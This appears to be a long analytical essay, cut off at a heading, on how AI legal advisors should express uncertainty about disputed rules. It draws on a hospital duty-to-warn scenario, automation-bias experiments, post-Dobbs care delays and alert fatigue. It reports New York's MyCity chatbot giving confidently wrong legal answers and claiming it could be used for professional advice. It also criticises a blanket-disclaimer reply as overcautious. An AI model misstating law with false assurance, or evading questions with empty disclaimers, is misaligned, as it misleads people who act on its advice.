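Governments were presenting unsettled law as clear long before chatbots did. In *Simplexity*, Blank and Osofsky (2017) studied the booklets in which the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) explains tax law to the public. They found what they call "simplexity", which they later defined on the blog Procedurally Taxing as presenting complex law "as if it is simple, without actual simplification of the underlying tax law". A booklet may state a clear rule on whether an expense is deductible even though the law is unsettled or has exceptions. A taxpayer who follows the booklet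 may then make a decision that doesn't accord with the actual law (University of Miami, *Smart Takes*, 2016).

Blank and Osofsky don't think the agency should stop simplifying its explanations of the law. Explaining the law in terms people can follow is part of its job, and most taxpayers couldn't use a booklet that listed every dispute. Blank and Osofsky see a trade-off between accuracy and clarity, and note that the simplified version sometimes favours the government and sometimes the taxpayer.

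An advisor that tells the manager "a threat for this weekend counts as imminent" does the same thing, and the unmentioned choice affects the patient and the target in opposite ways. An IRS booklet at least gives every reader the same simplification, which critics can find and complain about, while a chatbot can give two hospitals opposite simplifications of the same rule.

New York City's MyCity chatbot is often cited alongside cases where unsettled law was made to look settled, but its fault was getting settled law wrong. The city launched it in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions about local rules. In The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), reporters describe asking whether a business could take workers' tips or refuse cash, and whether landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. The bot said yes each time, in the same assured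 tone it would have used for a correct answer. All three answers were wrong, apart from rare exceptions for vouchers.

Futurism's *Fight City Hall* reports that the bot correctly recited the rule that employers must report tips, but wrongly concluded that "therefore" an employer could take a portion of them. A reader who checked the quoted rule would have found it accurate. Quoting the text is necessary, but it doesn't show that the conclusion follows.

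After the first reports, the city told visitors to the bot's page not to use its responses as legal or professional advice. This warning was the same for every question, so it couldn't help anyone tell a good answer from a bad one. When a reporter then asked the bot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it replied that it could. The city later made visitors accept the bot's limitations before using it. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that a new mayor called the tool "functionally unusable", and that the city had taken it down by 4 February 2026. No one has counted how many businesses acted on its answers.

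### Three replies to the night manager

The night manager has asked whether staff may warn the person the patient threatened. The first possible reply is a flat yes.

> Yes. The federal privacy rule allows you to warn the person he threatened.

This is quick to read and leads to the act with the lower expected loss on the invented numbers used earlier, but it can mislead the manager when the advisor is wrong. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who saw unhedged answers were right only a third of the time on questions the system got wrong, about half the rate of people with no AI. The manager also learns nothing useful for the next case. If another patient says next month that one day he'll get even, the manager may remember that the rule allows warnings.

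The second is a blanket disclaimer.

> I'm an AI and can't give legal advice. Privacy law is complex, and how it applies depends on the circumstances. I recommend consulting a qualified lawyer before you disclose any patient information.

This reply is the worst of the three, although each sentence in it is defensible. It would fit any question about patient privacy, so the manager learns nothing about this one. It expresses doubt about the advisor, which is the kind of doubt that Gaertig and Simmons found people dislike. It refers the manager to someone who isn't answering the phone, and the words "before you disclose" make not disclosing the default. None of the experiments above tested a pure refusal, but with the nearest phrase in *Relying on the Unreliable*, "I cannot provide a definitive answer, maybe it's", people relied on the answer 4 per cent of the time.

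The third takes under half a minute to read.

> I would warn the person he named before he leaves the building. I'd say who made the threat and when he said he would carry it out, but leave out his diagnosis. The federal privacy rule allows this for a "serious and imminent" threat but doesn't define "imminent". The reading that covers this weekend is slightly stronger than the one that doesn't. If the nurse thinks he may have said "one day" and not "this weekend", I'd hold off on the warning, because the rule probably doesn't cover that. I'd also call the psychiatrist on duty, who may reassess him whichever reading is right. I haven't checked your state's law, which may require a warning.

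Evidence supports some of this wording. The doubt about "imminent" is expressed impersonally and the gap in knowledge of state law in the first person, which matches how participants in the 2023 experiment explained the two kinds of hedge. "Slightly stronger than" is a comparison, a form of uncertainty that people didn't think less of advisors for using. The reply also defines the dispute in the text rather than behind a link, and doesn't give a percentage that nobody has checked.

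Other parts rest on reasoning alone. Nobody has tested whether naming the disputed word makes readers weigh an answer more carefully than a general hedge does, or whether naming the fact that matters leads them to ask the nurse. The experiments with AI answers used questions with a correct answer, so they can't show how people respond when two readings are both defensible. Putting the act first is also risky. It suits someone in a hurry, but a manager who stops after the first sentence will miss the doubt, as if the reply had been the flat yes.

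The weakest word in the reply is "slightly", which readers may take to mean anything from an even chance to a fairly safe bet. The 2026 studies give little reason to trust a model to choose it well. The reply also assumes a particular balance between the patient's privacy and the target's safety. Another clause could leave that judgement to the manager ("unless you think a wrongful warning would do more harm than a wrongful silence"), but it would make the reply longer, and tired readers tend to skip such clauses.

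## How time pressure changes reliance on advice

People in the hedging experiments could take their time answering, but the night manager has only until the patient leaves. A smaller set of experiments put people under time pressure, or made mistakes more serious, and measured how far they followed an AI's advice. Most of the tasks were medical, and none involved working out what a rule means.

### Automation bias and anchoring

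Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice. For example, the manager might warn nobody because the advisor wrongly said that a weekend threat can never be imminent. People make errors of omission when they overlook something the machine didn't mention. The manager might never ask about state law, for instance, because the advisor hadn't brought it up.

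Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. In the usual explanation, people start from that anchor and adjust away from it, but adjusting takes effort, so they stop once they reach a plausible answer. A deadline should therefore make them stop sooner. The anchor is often the machine's advice, but it can also be the person's own first guess, in which case anchoring makes people too slow to accept advice.

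### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far someone moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose the manager thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the rule permits a warning. The advisor says 80 per cent, and the manager moves to 50 per cent. The weight of advice is (50 − 40) / (80 − 40), or 0.25. Someone who ignores the advice scores 0, and someone who adopts it fully scores 1.

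In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) note that people typically move about 30 per cent of the way towards advice, although moving halfway would generally be reasonable when the advice is well-meant and independent. A high weight on advice is therefore not necessarily a fault. The formula does not include the correct answer, so it gives 0.25 whether the advisor was right or wrong.

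The formula fails when the advice equals the first estimate, because it then divides by zero. It can also give values below 0 or above 1. Rosbach and colleagues used a variant that stays between the two:

reliance = |final − initial| / (|final − advice| + |final − initial|)

The variant also gives 0.25 for the manager who moved from 40 to 50. If the manager had reacted against the advice and dropped to 30, the first formula would give −0.25 and the variant 0.17. The variant therefore counts a move away from the advice as slight reliance.

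### Pathologists with ten seconds

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they judged the same images again, this time with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, a ten-second countdown ran for half the images. The AI was a working system that did very well on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

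Average reliance, on the variant measure, rose significantly in the statistical sense, from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. An earlier paper on the experiment, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), reports 0.49 and 0.55, but it appears to use the same 560 estimates, so it doesn't independently confirm the result. It also reports that the experts' confidence hardly changed, at 3.65 out of 5 without the countdown and 3.63 with it, even though they relied on the AI more.

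The researchers then counted how often experts who had been right alone gave a wrong estimate after wrong advice from the AI. They treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 per cent, the minimum for a type of DNA test. These harmful reversals occurred in 38 of the 560 estimates, about 7 per cent, with 19 under the countdown and 19 without it. In another 29 cases, correct advice led an expert who had been wrong to a correct estimate.

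Time pressure increased reliance but did not increase the number of harmful reversals. Rosbach and colleagues argue that it made those reversals more severe, because the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without. This conclusion is weaker than the one about reliance because it comes from only 19 cases in each group, the errors varied widely, and the researchers did no significance test on them.

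The 7 per cent figure also needs careful interpretation because its denominator includes every estimate for which the AI was right, where no such reversal could happen. Nobody judged the images twice without AI, so some experts may have changed their answers after two weeks regardless of the AI's advice.

Relying more on the AI under the countdown may have been sensible. Working alone, the experts were off by an average of 13.6 points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With the AI, they were off by 11.7 and 12.2. When people's own estimates become less accurate, they have good reason to give more weight to another estimate. A study covered in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern. Time limits made clinicians' unaided diagnoses worse, but clinicians with AI support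 did as well under a time limit as colleagues without one.

### Advice before or after a first judgement

Whether a deadline makes people follow advice or resist it seems to depend largely on what they saw first.

In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), Rastogi and colleagues had 47 crowd workers predict whether students would pass a course. After practising, the participants saw the AI's prediction alongside each student's details. For eight questions that participants should have been able to get right, the researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction. Participants rejected the wrong prediction 48 per cent of the time when they had 10 seconds per question, and 67 per cent of the time when they had 25 seconds. The trend was only just statistically significant.

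In a study by Cao and colleagues, people gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. Participants with more time were more likely to switch to the AI's answer, according to the summary by Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*. Anchoring can explain both this result and the seemingly opposite one from the other experiment. People in a hurry stayed close to whatever came first, which was their own answer in Cao's study and the AI's prediction in the other. The pathologists' results fit this too. Their unaided estimates were two weeks old, and in the second round they could see the AI's number as they worked.

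The explanation may be too simple. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) describes Cao's results as more mixed, with the direction of the effect depending on the task and on when the time pressure began.

Swaroop and colleagues compared showing AI advice before and after people gave their own answer. Participants solved logic puzzles in which they prescribed medicine to sick aliens. Some saw the AI's recommendation and explanation at the start, some only after answering, some saw a mixture, and some had no AI. In an experiment with 316 people, those under time pressure who saw the advice first were quicker than the other groups and followed wrong advice more often. The researchers didn't see this pattern without time pressure. According to Mastrianni and colleagues, accuracy under pressure was similar whenever the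 advice came, so showing it first saved time with little overall loss of accuracy.

An advisor could ask the manager "What do you think the rule allows?" before answering. Earlier work that Swaroop and colleagues cite found that asking first reduces overreliance, but it can also make people dismiss good advice after working to reach their own view. The manager would also lose time, and may have no view of the law. Asking what the patient said seems a better use of the time.

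The best order may also differ from person to person. Swaroop and colleagues could use people's behavior in the first half of a session to predict who would overrely on advice in the second half. They suggest showing those people advice later to slow them down. A hospital's advisor could hardly make such a prediction about a manager who asks one urgent question a month.

Time pressure can also affect how people use advice after the pressure ends. In a smaller experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timer on and off between five-minute blocks. People changed how they used the AI when they first came under time pressure, and they mostly kept using it that way once the timer was off. A manager who has rushed all evening might do the same with a question they have an hour to answer.

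### Trauma clinicians and a late recommendation

Mastrianni and colleagues recruited 35 surgeons, physicians and other advanced clinicians who make urgent decisions for a living, and excluded one from the analysis because of technical problems. Each clinician listened to 12 simulated cases of injured children, based on real ones, and decided whether the child needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. The recordings lasted a minute and a half on average, and clinicians had another 30 seconds to decide after each one ended.

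In three cases the clinicians had no AI support. In another three they had a display that collected the findings as they came in and marked the abnormal ones. In the other six the display also showed a risk level and a recommendation when the recording ended. The researchers simulated the AI and made a quarter of the recommendations wrong.

The odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times as high with information and a recommendation as with no support (95 per cent confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). With information alone they were 1.26 times as high as with no support, which was not a statistically significant difference. The two displays also didn't differ significantly from each other, so these results don't establish that adding the recommendation helped.

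The timing of the answers adds to the doubt. In 134 of the 408 decisions with a recommendation, the clinician had answered and moved on before it appeared. Clinicians switched from a wrong answer to a right one after a correct recommendation only 15 times. The two displays looked the same while the recording was still playing, yet of the final answers clinicians chose during that time, 64 per cent were right in the recommendation cases and 55 per cent in the information-only cases. Expecting a recommendation may have made clinicians more careful, and chance could also explain part of the gap.

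Clinicians showed little sign of deferring to wrong advice. Wrong recommendations appeared in time to affect 71 decisions, and clinicians switched to a wrong answer in two of them. They also showed little sign of paralysis, running out of time on only eight of 816 decisions, although a simulated patient is a less demanding test of this than a real one.

Clinicians gave about half of their first answers after the ambulance report and vital signs but before the physical examination findings, and they changed only 11 per cent of their answers. A manager in a hurry may also decide early, before reaching the main caveat if the advisor puts it at the end.

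Afterwards, 18 participants said they had considered the recommendations and 12 said they had ignored them. Some worried about the legal consequences of going against a recommendation. Managers at a hospital that stores its advisor's replies would have the same worry, which would give them a reason to follow the advice regardless of its quality.

### Pharmacists who could see the AI's confidence

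*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which showing an AI's uncertainty did not slow people down. Such a delay would matter most when time is short, but the trial measured speed without setting a deadline. Thirty US pharmacists compared photographs of filled medicine bottles with reference images, and accepted or rejected each one. They did 100 checks alone and 100 with an AI. For half of the pharmacists, the AI showed only whether the pill's features matched. The other half also saw a chart of the probabilities behind its answer.

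| Situation | Correct without AI | Correct with AI, confidence hidden | Correct with AI, confidence shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug, AI rejects it | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong drug, AI approves it | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right drug, AI approves it | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right drug, AI rejects it | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| All checks | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

Pharmacists who saw the chart decided faster than those who didn't in all four situations, by about 0.3 to 1.9 seconds. When the AI rejected the right drug, for example, those who saw the chart took 7.6 seconds and those who didn't took 9.3. Pharmacists who saw the chart were also faster than pharmacists working alone, except in that situation.

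Lester and colleagues conclude that showing the AI's confidence helps protect pharmacists against bad advice to approve a wrong drug. The evidence for this is thin. Each pharmacist saw only two such cases with the AI, so the accuracy rates of 83.3 per cent with confidence shown and 76.7 per cent without it represent 25 and 23 correct decisions out of 30. Across all cases, accuracy was slightly higher without the confidence display.

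The chart seems to have made pharmacists less willing to go along with an approval. They rejected about 6 per cent of the right drugs that the AI had approved, compared with about 1 per cent among those who didn't see the chart. This is a good trade in a pharmacy, because a needless rejection leads to a second look, while a missed error can poison someone. The night manager has no similarly safe way to be cautious, because holding back means staying silent, and the target may die as a result. If a display of doubt makes people hold back, it could protect patients but stop the manager from acting.

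### Higher stakes without a clock

In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) found that people checked advice less carefully when a mistake would be serious, contrary to Johnson's expectation. In the experiment, which had no time limit, 52 crowd workers diagnosed a made-up disease in pictures of creatures built from blocks, first alone and then with an AI that was wrong on 12 of 40 pictures. One group read that the disease was mild, and had a £1.50 bonus at risk. The other read that it was life-threatening, and could lose a £4.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 90 per cent.

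The high-stakes group took longer over each decision but was no more accurate, and it followed the AI's wrong advice more often. When participants had answered correctly on their own but the AI was wrong, the typical member of the low-stakes group kept the right answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent in the high-stakes group. This difference was just short of statistical significance.

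In the low-stakes group, longer decisions were associated with keeping a correct answer. The published estimates suggest that this association disappeared when the stakes were raised. The odds ratio for time is 3.09, and raised stakes multiply it by 0.32, which gives almost exactly 1, meaning almost no association. Johnson instead writes that longer decisions under raised stakes were associated with more deference to wrong advice.

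This seems to conflict with Rastogi's finding that more time helps people reject wrong advice. But Rastogi and colleagues assigned the time at random, while Johnson's participants chose how long to take, and people probably take longer on cases that confuse them. Johnson's two groups also rated the task as equally important, so it is unclear how much they felt the difference in stakes. The manager faces high stakes and a deadline together, and none of these experiments varied both.

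### Why the results conflict

Jackson and colleagues reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI and found conflicting results on most questions. Their main explanation is that relying more on an AI helps clinicians who are worse than it, while those who are better mostly stand to lose. Several studies found that experts accept advice less readily than novices do, which makes them harder to mislead but also harder to help. The researchers recommend that designers aim for "appropriate trust", in which people accept only advice that deserves it, instead of trying to raise trust in general.

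Studies also disagree because they measure different things. Rosbach and colleagues' experiment is evidence that time pressure increases automation bias if one measures reliance, but evidence that it doesn't if one counts reversals. The kind of advice also matters. One study in the review found that people agreed more with an AI that told them what to do than with one that conveyed the same sort of information neutrally. "I would warn the person he named" is an example of telling someone what to do.

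The evidence comes from a narrow range of settings. Of the 45 studies, 36 concerned diagnosis, 29 used images or video, three used large language models, and only two took place in real clinical work.

### How FDA treats a short deadline

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to decide when a clinician's own review is enough of a safeguard. Clinical decision support is software that gives health workers patient-specific information or recommendations. By law, it isn't a medical device if it meets four criteria, so FDA doesn't oversee it as one. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the criteria.

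The fourth criterion requires that the software be intended to let a health professional "independently review the basis for the recommendations", so that the professional isn't meant to "rely primarily" on them for a decision about a patient. FDA considers software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to fail this criterion, because the professional is "unlikely to have sufficient time" for the review. The guidance is not binding. Software that fails the criterion counts as a device, so FDA can apply its device requirements, but the software is not banned.

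A deadline can change how FDA oversees a medical program. For example, FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements for a program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from ordinary medical information, but it will oversee the same program as a device if the prediction covers the next 24 hours.

Officials qualified this at a public briefing in March. According to the transcript, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), software that predicts harm within 24 hours doesn't always fail the fourth criterion, and use in acute care doesn't by itself make software a device. A tool built on a large language model can meet the criterion if it gives the professional enough information to review the basis of its advice.

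FDA also states that automation bias increases in urgent situations, citing a 2004 conference paper. The pathologists' results only partly support this. But FDA's main argument doesn't depend on this increase, because a person who has no time to review advice can't check it, however sceptical they are.

An advisor that interprets a privacy rule probably falls outside this scheme, because the criteria concern preventing, diagnosing or treating disease. The argument still applies to Axon's instruction that police officers verify each answer. A legal advisor has one advantage over the pathologists' AI, because its answers rest partly on a short text. The manager can read the sentence containing "imminent" in ten seconds, though that won't show how courts have interpreted the word.

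### From diagnoses to disputed rules

The tendency to stay close to whatever came first probably carries over to legal advice, because it doesn't depend on there being a right answer. If the advisor gives the wider reading of "imminent" first, a hurried manager will probably give the narrow one less thought. A manager who already leans towards a warning may also stick to that first view, even if the advisor disagrees.

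The error rates don't carry over to unclear rules. Rosbach and colleagues could count harmful reversals only because experts had already identified the tumour cells in the images. Mastrianni and colleagues removed four of their 28 candidate cases because two physicians disagreed about whether the child had needed blood, but a study of unclear rules should keep such cases. One surgeon in Mastrianni's experiment objected to the AI because many such decisions "are based on values and not data", which is even more true of a choice between a patient's privacy and a stranger's safety.

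When a rule's meaning is disputed, a researcher could still measure how far the manager moved towards the advice, but couldn't call the move a mistake just because the advisor took the wider reading. The researcher would need another test for deference, such as whether the manager would have followed the narrow reading just as readily if the advisor had given it.

The manager would probably rely on the advice more than the clinicians did. Among the pathologists, those with more experience relied on it less. Most hospital managers are novices in privacy law, and a manager who hasn't first made their own estimate has nothing to compare with the advisor's answer.

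Extra time may also help less when the question is what a rule means. With more time, Rastogi's participants got better at rejecting wrong predictions on the questions they knew enough to answer. On the other questions, the AI was wrong about a quarter of the time, but participants disagreed with it only about 10 per cent of the time, however long they had. Likewise, ten more minutes are unlikely to make the manager a better judge of what "imminent" means.

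## How unclear rules and excess warnings lead to delay or neglect

Unlike the participants in those experiments, doctors who treat pregnancy emergencies in US states that ban abortion risk prison for a wrong answer, and they sometimes have very little time to decide whether an exception covers their patient. In June 2022 the Supreme Court's *Dobbs* decision ended federal protection for abortion rights. According to *Training by Travel* (2025), more than a dozen states now enforce near-total bans. The bans have exceptions for medical emergencies, but the wording varies between states. Whatever one thinks of the laws, what doctors did when they were unsure of an exception is useful evidence about unclear rules, although none of the studies involved an AI advisor.

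### Waiting for legal clearance

Sabbath, McKetchnie and colleagues (2024) interviewed 54 obstetrician-gynecologists from 13 states for *US Obstetrician-Gynecologists' Perceived Impacts of Post–Dobbs v Jackson State Abortion Bans*. Many described delaying care they thought necessary until the patient risked death or permanent harm, or the fetal heart had stopped. One said the hospital's legal team had told doctors to wait for sepsis or haemorrhage, and asked, "Is a 5% risk of death enough? Does it take 20%?" Some emergencies came in the middle of the night, when calls to the legal team went unanswered. One doctor described repeatedly transfusing a bleeding patient while lacking legal cover to end the pregnancy.

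For *Experiences of Obstetrician-Gynecologists Providing Pregnancy Care After Dobbs*, Cutler, Hale and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 OB-GYNs in Wisconsin, where many people read an 1849 law as banning abortion except to "save the life of the mother". Under this law, some hospitals let doctors end a pregnancy for complications where others forbade it. One doctor described a patient whose waters had broken long before the fetus could survive. The doctor could not offer to induce labour until the patient had an infection or began to haemorrhage. She became infected, went into intensive care, and spent five days in hospital instead of less than two.

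*Impact of Abortion Bans on Emergency Care for Patients With Vaginal Bleeding* (Alexander, LaRoche and colleagues, 2026) draws on six weeks of observation, spread over 14 months, in one Indiana emergency department and interviews with 20 of its clinicians. Several clinicians said they had delayed care or called in obstetric colleagues unnecessarily. Some had only monitored a miscarriage when drugs or surgery might have been better.

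Under abortion bans, referral to a specialist often left doctors' doubt unresolved, because the doubt was about the law and the specialist's extra expertise was in medicine. For *Effects of Abortion Bans on the Physician Workforce*, Newton-Hoe, Landay and colleagues (2026) interviewed 55 physicians in 14 states. Family and emergency doctors deferred to OB-GYNs, and some OB-GYNs deferred to specialists in high-risk pregnancy. One OB-GYN remarked that any colleague could say a patient in heart failure shouldn't be pregnant.

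### From vague wording to delay

Delay starts when an abortion law uses a phrase such as "save the life of the mother" without specifying how likely death must be. Severe penalties then make performing an illegal abortion a much worse mistake for the doctor than waiting too long. In Texas, according to ProPublica (2026), a doctor convicted over an illegal abortion can lose their licence and face $100,000 in fines and up to 99 years in prison. In terms of the expected-loss rule, the doctor bears most of the loss from acting wrongly, but waiting mostly harms the patient.

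Hospital lawyers may add caution because their client is the hospital. Some of the Wisconsin doctors thought the legal advice protected the health system more than it protected them or their patients. Some hospitals there forbade staff to give patients written information about abortion, although the 1849 law didn't restrict counselling. For *Doctors' duty to provide abortion information*, Oberman and Lehmann (2023) interviewed 25 doctors in a state they didn't name. One said the hospital's counsel feared doctors couldn't even give a patient the phone number of a clinic in a neighbouring state.

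The doctor then waits for a sign that nobody could dispute, such as sepsis. In Hart's terms, the patient has to get sicker to move from the penumbra of the exception into its core. Similarly, the night manager could do nothing until Saturday, when "imminent" would clearly apply.

These studies all interviewed clinicians, not the lawyers who advised them. The evidence that vague wording led to cautious advice therefore comes from clinicians' accounts of what their lawyers said. Some lawyers may have given more nuanced answers than the clinicians remember.

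### How far to trust the interviews

Interviews can show how a delay came about, but not how common such delays are. Of the 54 participants in Sabbath and colleagues' study, 50 reported that they or their colleagues had been unable to follow clinical standards because of the law. That 93 per cent is not an estimate of how many doctors delayed emergency care, because the participants were volunteers and their answers included colleagues' experiences and non-emergency care.

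People with strong views may also be more willing to take part. Oberman and Lehmann tried hard to recruit doctors who called themselves "pro-life", but none would meet them. They also did their interviews soon after the ban began, when doctors may have been overcorrecting. Alexander and colleagues warn that clinicians may misremember cases or hold back anything legally doubtful, and that one large teaching hospital may not resemble rural hospitals.

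Patient records give some independent support to the doctors' accounts of waiting. ProPublica found that sepsis in second-trimester pregnancy losses in Texas rose by more than 50 per cent after the state's 2021 ban, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes or show which delays came from legal doubt.

### Was the rule unclear, or did people misread it?

Supporters of the Texas abortion ban say its medical exception was always clear. Texas Alliance for Life (2026), which campaigns against abortion, points out that the exception never required a danger to be imminent and that the state's Supreme Court upheld it as clear in 2024. The state medical board later disciplined three physicians over the care of two pregnant women who died. The group takes this as confirmation that doctors had failed to act when the law allowed them to.

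Others on the same side explain why doctors misunderstood the law. Charlotte Lozier Institute's *Texas Pro-Life “Trigger Law” Allows Doctors to Provide Life-Saving Care to Women* quotes Ingrid Skop, an OB-GYN, as saying that some doctors were relying on "media pundits and rhetoric, instead of reading the actual law". Texas Right to Life blames both false claims in the media and the medical board's years of silence.

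The Indiana study supports part of this. Some clinicians wrongly believed that a patient breaks state law by ending her own pregnancy. One described a colleague who had a very sick patient and asked whether recommending an abortion was even legal.

But a rule may be clear to a court while a doctor who has read every word of it still can't tell how a court will apply it. ProPublica describes how Damla Karsan, a Houston OB-GYN, judged in 2023 that her patient Kate Cox qualified for the medical exception to Texas's abortion ban. A lower court agreed, but the attorney general appealed, and the Texas Supreme Court ruled that Karsan hadn't done enough to show that Cox's life was at risk.

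The two explanations call for different remedies. Good advice can correct a misreading in seconds, but it can do much less about an uncertain standard backed by a long prison sentence.

### What Texas changed in 2025

In a newspaper article, state senator Bryan Hughes, who wrote one of the Texas abortion bans, called it "plenty clear" about emergencies. He then filed a bill to clarify the ban, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas Republicans seek to clarify when doctors can intervene under abortion bans* (2025). Anti-abortion groups and medical associations both helped to write the bill. Hughes still said that most hospitals and doctors were "getting this right", The Public's Radio reported.

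The Texas Legislature's *Life of the Mother Act* passed that spring with four votes against. It made several changes or clarifications:

- a doctor may act before the danger is imminent or the patient has suffered any harm;
- "life-threatening" means "capable of causing death or potentially fatal";
- a doctor who discusses an exception with an attorney isn't aiding or abetting an illegal abortion;
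- doctors who provide obstetric care must take a course on the law, and the state bar must offer one to lawyers.

The act also confirms that the state bears the burden of proof, as the Texas Medical Association explains.

The state's Supreme Court had already made the point about imminence in 2023, and the medical board repeated it in 2024, yet the Tribune found in March 2025 that doctors and their lawyers were still confused and afraid. An AI advisor could therefore have given a correct answer, backed by a court decision, and still not have persuaded a doctor to act.

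ProPublica obtained the medical board's course, which has 43 slides and nine example cases. Medical and legal experts who reviewed it said the examples were the most straightforward ones. The course doesn't explain when a doctor may act for a patient whose chronic illness makes pregnancy dangerous. It says the risk of prosecution is "extremely low" for doctors who follow the evidence and document their cases. Karsan welcomed the course but said "having to defend your decision is still scary".

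There is little evidence yet on whether the act has reduced delays. Klibanoff (2026), in *Austin area hospitals denied miscarriage care, complaint alleges*, reports a federal complaint by a woman who says two hospitals refused to treat her miscarriage in October 2025, four months after the act took effect. This is an allegation, and a single case couldn't show whether delays have become rarer. Aldridge (2026), in *These Texas doctors want to make sure people know their abortion rights*, reports that experts said it would take time to learn whether the act saves lives. In Wisconsin, some hospitals resumed abortion care after a court ruled in December 2023 that the 1849 law didn't apply to voluntary abortions, but others were still citing legal uncertainty in February 2025.

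### What better advice could change

An advisor could have corrected the Indiana clinicians' misreadings and answered at night when the legal team didn't. It could have told a Texas doctor in 2024 that the danger need not be imminent, and quoted the court. It could also have distinguished the law from the hospital's policy. A doctor who hears "we can't do that" should know whether the legislature forbade it or the hospital's lawyer was being careful, even if the doctor has to follow the policy.

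But no advisor can say what chance of death makes a condition life-threatening if the law doesn't specify one. A fixed limit gives more certainty. In *Ethical perspectives of obstetricians and gynecologists on induced abortion and conscientious objection* (2026), doctors in Türkiye described the country's 10-week limit on abortion as reassuring. A fixed threshold for the risk of death would be harder to apply, because doctors can count weeks far more exactly than they can estimate a patient's chance of dying.

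Advice also can't shorten a prison sentence or pay for a defence. Several Wisconsin doctors said their malpractice insurance wouldn't cover a criminal charge. Nearly all the Indiana clinicians valued strong hospital support, particularly from lawyers they could reach. Part of that value probably comes from sharing responsibility, which a chatbot can't do. The Texas act's protection for legal consultations names attorneys and doesn't mention software.

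### Warnings that people stop reading

An AI advisor could respond to unclear rules by mentioning every possible doubt. Hospitals have tried something similar with software that warns doctors about drug doses, allergies and interactions. Doctors can override a warning by going ahead despite it, and after seeing too many irrelevant warnings they may start to overlook them, a tendency called alert fatigue.

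*Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026) cites a health system whose inpatient staff received 53,106 pop-up alerts a month and spent about 71 hours on them in total, an average of less than five seconds each. Staff at two Saudi hospitals overrode 95 per cent of 4.4 million alerts, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022).

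A high override rate doesn't prove that doctors are neglecting alerts. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46 and 96 per cent of alerts. Reviewers judged between 29 and 100 per cent of those overrides appropriate. All five of the studies that looked at harm from inappropriate overrides found more adverse drug effects.

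The reason for an override matters. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025), clinicians overrode 60 per cent of alerts about blood pressure in kidney patients (742 of 1,243). In 650 of those overrides, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient, which are sensible responses if they followed through.

*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts* (2025) examined alerts warning that a patient's genes affected how they processed certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 37 per cent of the alerts overall, but 60 per cent for patients who had taken such a painkiller before and 4 per cent for the rest. Clinicians seem to have used what they knew about the patient, although a drug that a patient has taken before isn't necessarily safe for them.

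### When most flags are false

In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) checked 382 alerts from an emergency department in Seoul against the patients' records. The alerts were lines of text that required no response, so they resemble a caveat in an advisor's reply more closely than pop-ups do.

| | Doctor responded appropriately | Doctor responded inappropriately | Unclear |
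|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant alert | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| Irrelevant alert | 340 | 8 | 6 |

In a study by Park and colleagues, doctors overrode 355 alerts. Of those overrides, 340 were justified, but the other 15 were among the 28 alerts that mattered. Overall, the doctors responded appropriately 353 times. A doctor who ignored every alert would have been right 354 times but would have missed all 28 real problems. These rates don't describe hospital alerts in general, because the researchers chose alerts for drugs where overrides were common and their reviewers often disagreed at first.

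The same arithmetic applies to an advisor that flags ambiguous rules. Let b be the share of questions with a second reading that would change what the person does. Let s be the share of those questions that the advisor flags, and f the share of all other questions that it flags by mistake. The share of flags that matter is then

sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff ask 1,000 questions, and that 50 of them involve a rule with a second reading that matters. A cautious advisor flags 45 of those 50, along with 190 of the other 950, so 19 per cent of its 235 flags matter. If it flagged every answer, 5 per cent would matter. A more selective advisor flags 40 of the 50 and only 19 of the others, so 68 per cent of its flags matter.

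The cautious advisor catches more ambiguities, but staff may notice fewer of them. If staff heed half of its flags, close to the 13 in 28 that doctors heeded in Seoul, they notice about 22 of the 50 ambiguities. If they heed 80 per cent of the selective advisor's flags, they notice 32.

The 80 per cent is a guess, because nobody has measured how attention to legal caveats changes with their accuracy. Experience with drug alerts at least suggests that people pay more attention to warnings when fewer are irrelevant. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) describes a medical centre where doctors received 48 alerts per admission, 92 per cent of them clinically insignificant. The centre cut the number of alerts by three quarters, and doctors accepted the remaining ones more readily.

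### When to raise an ambiguity

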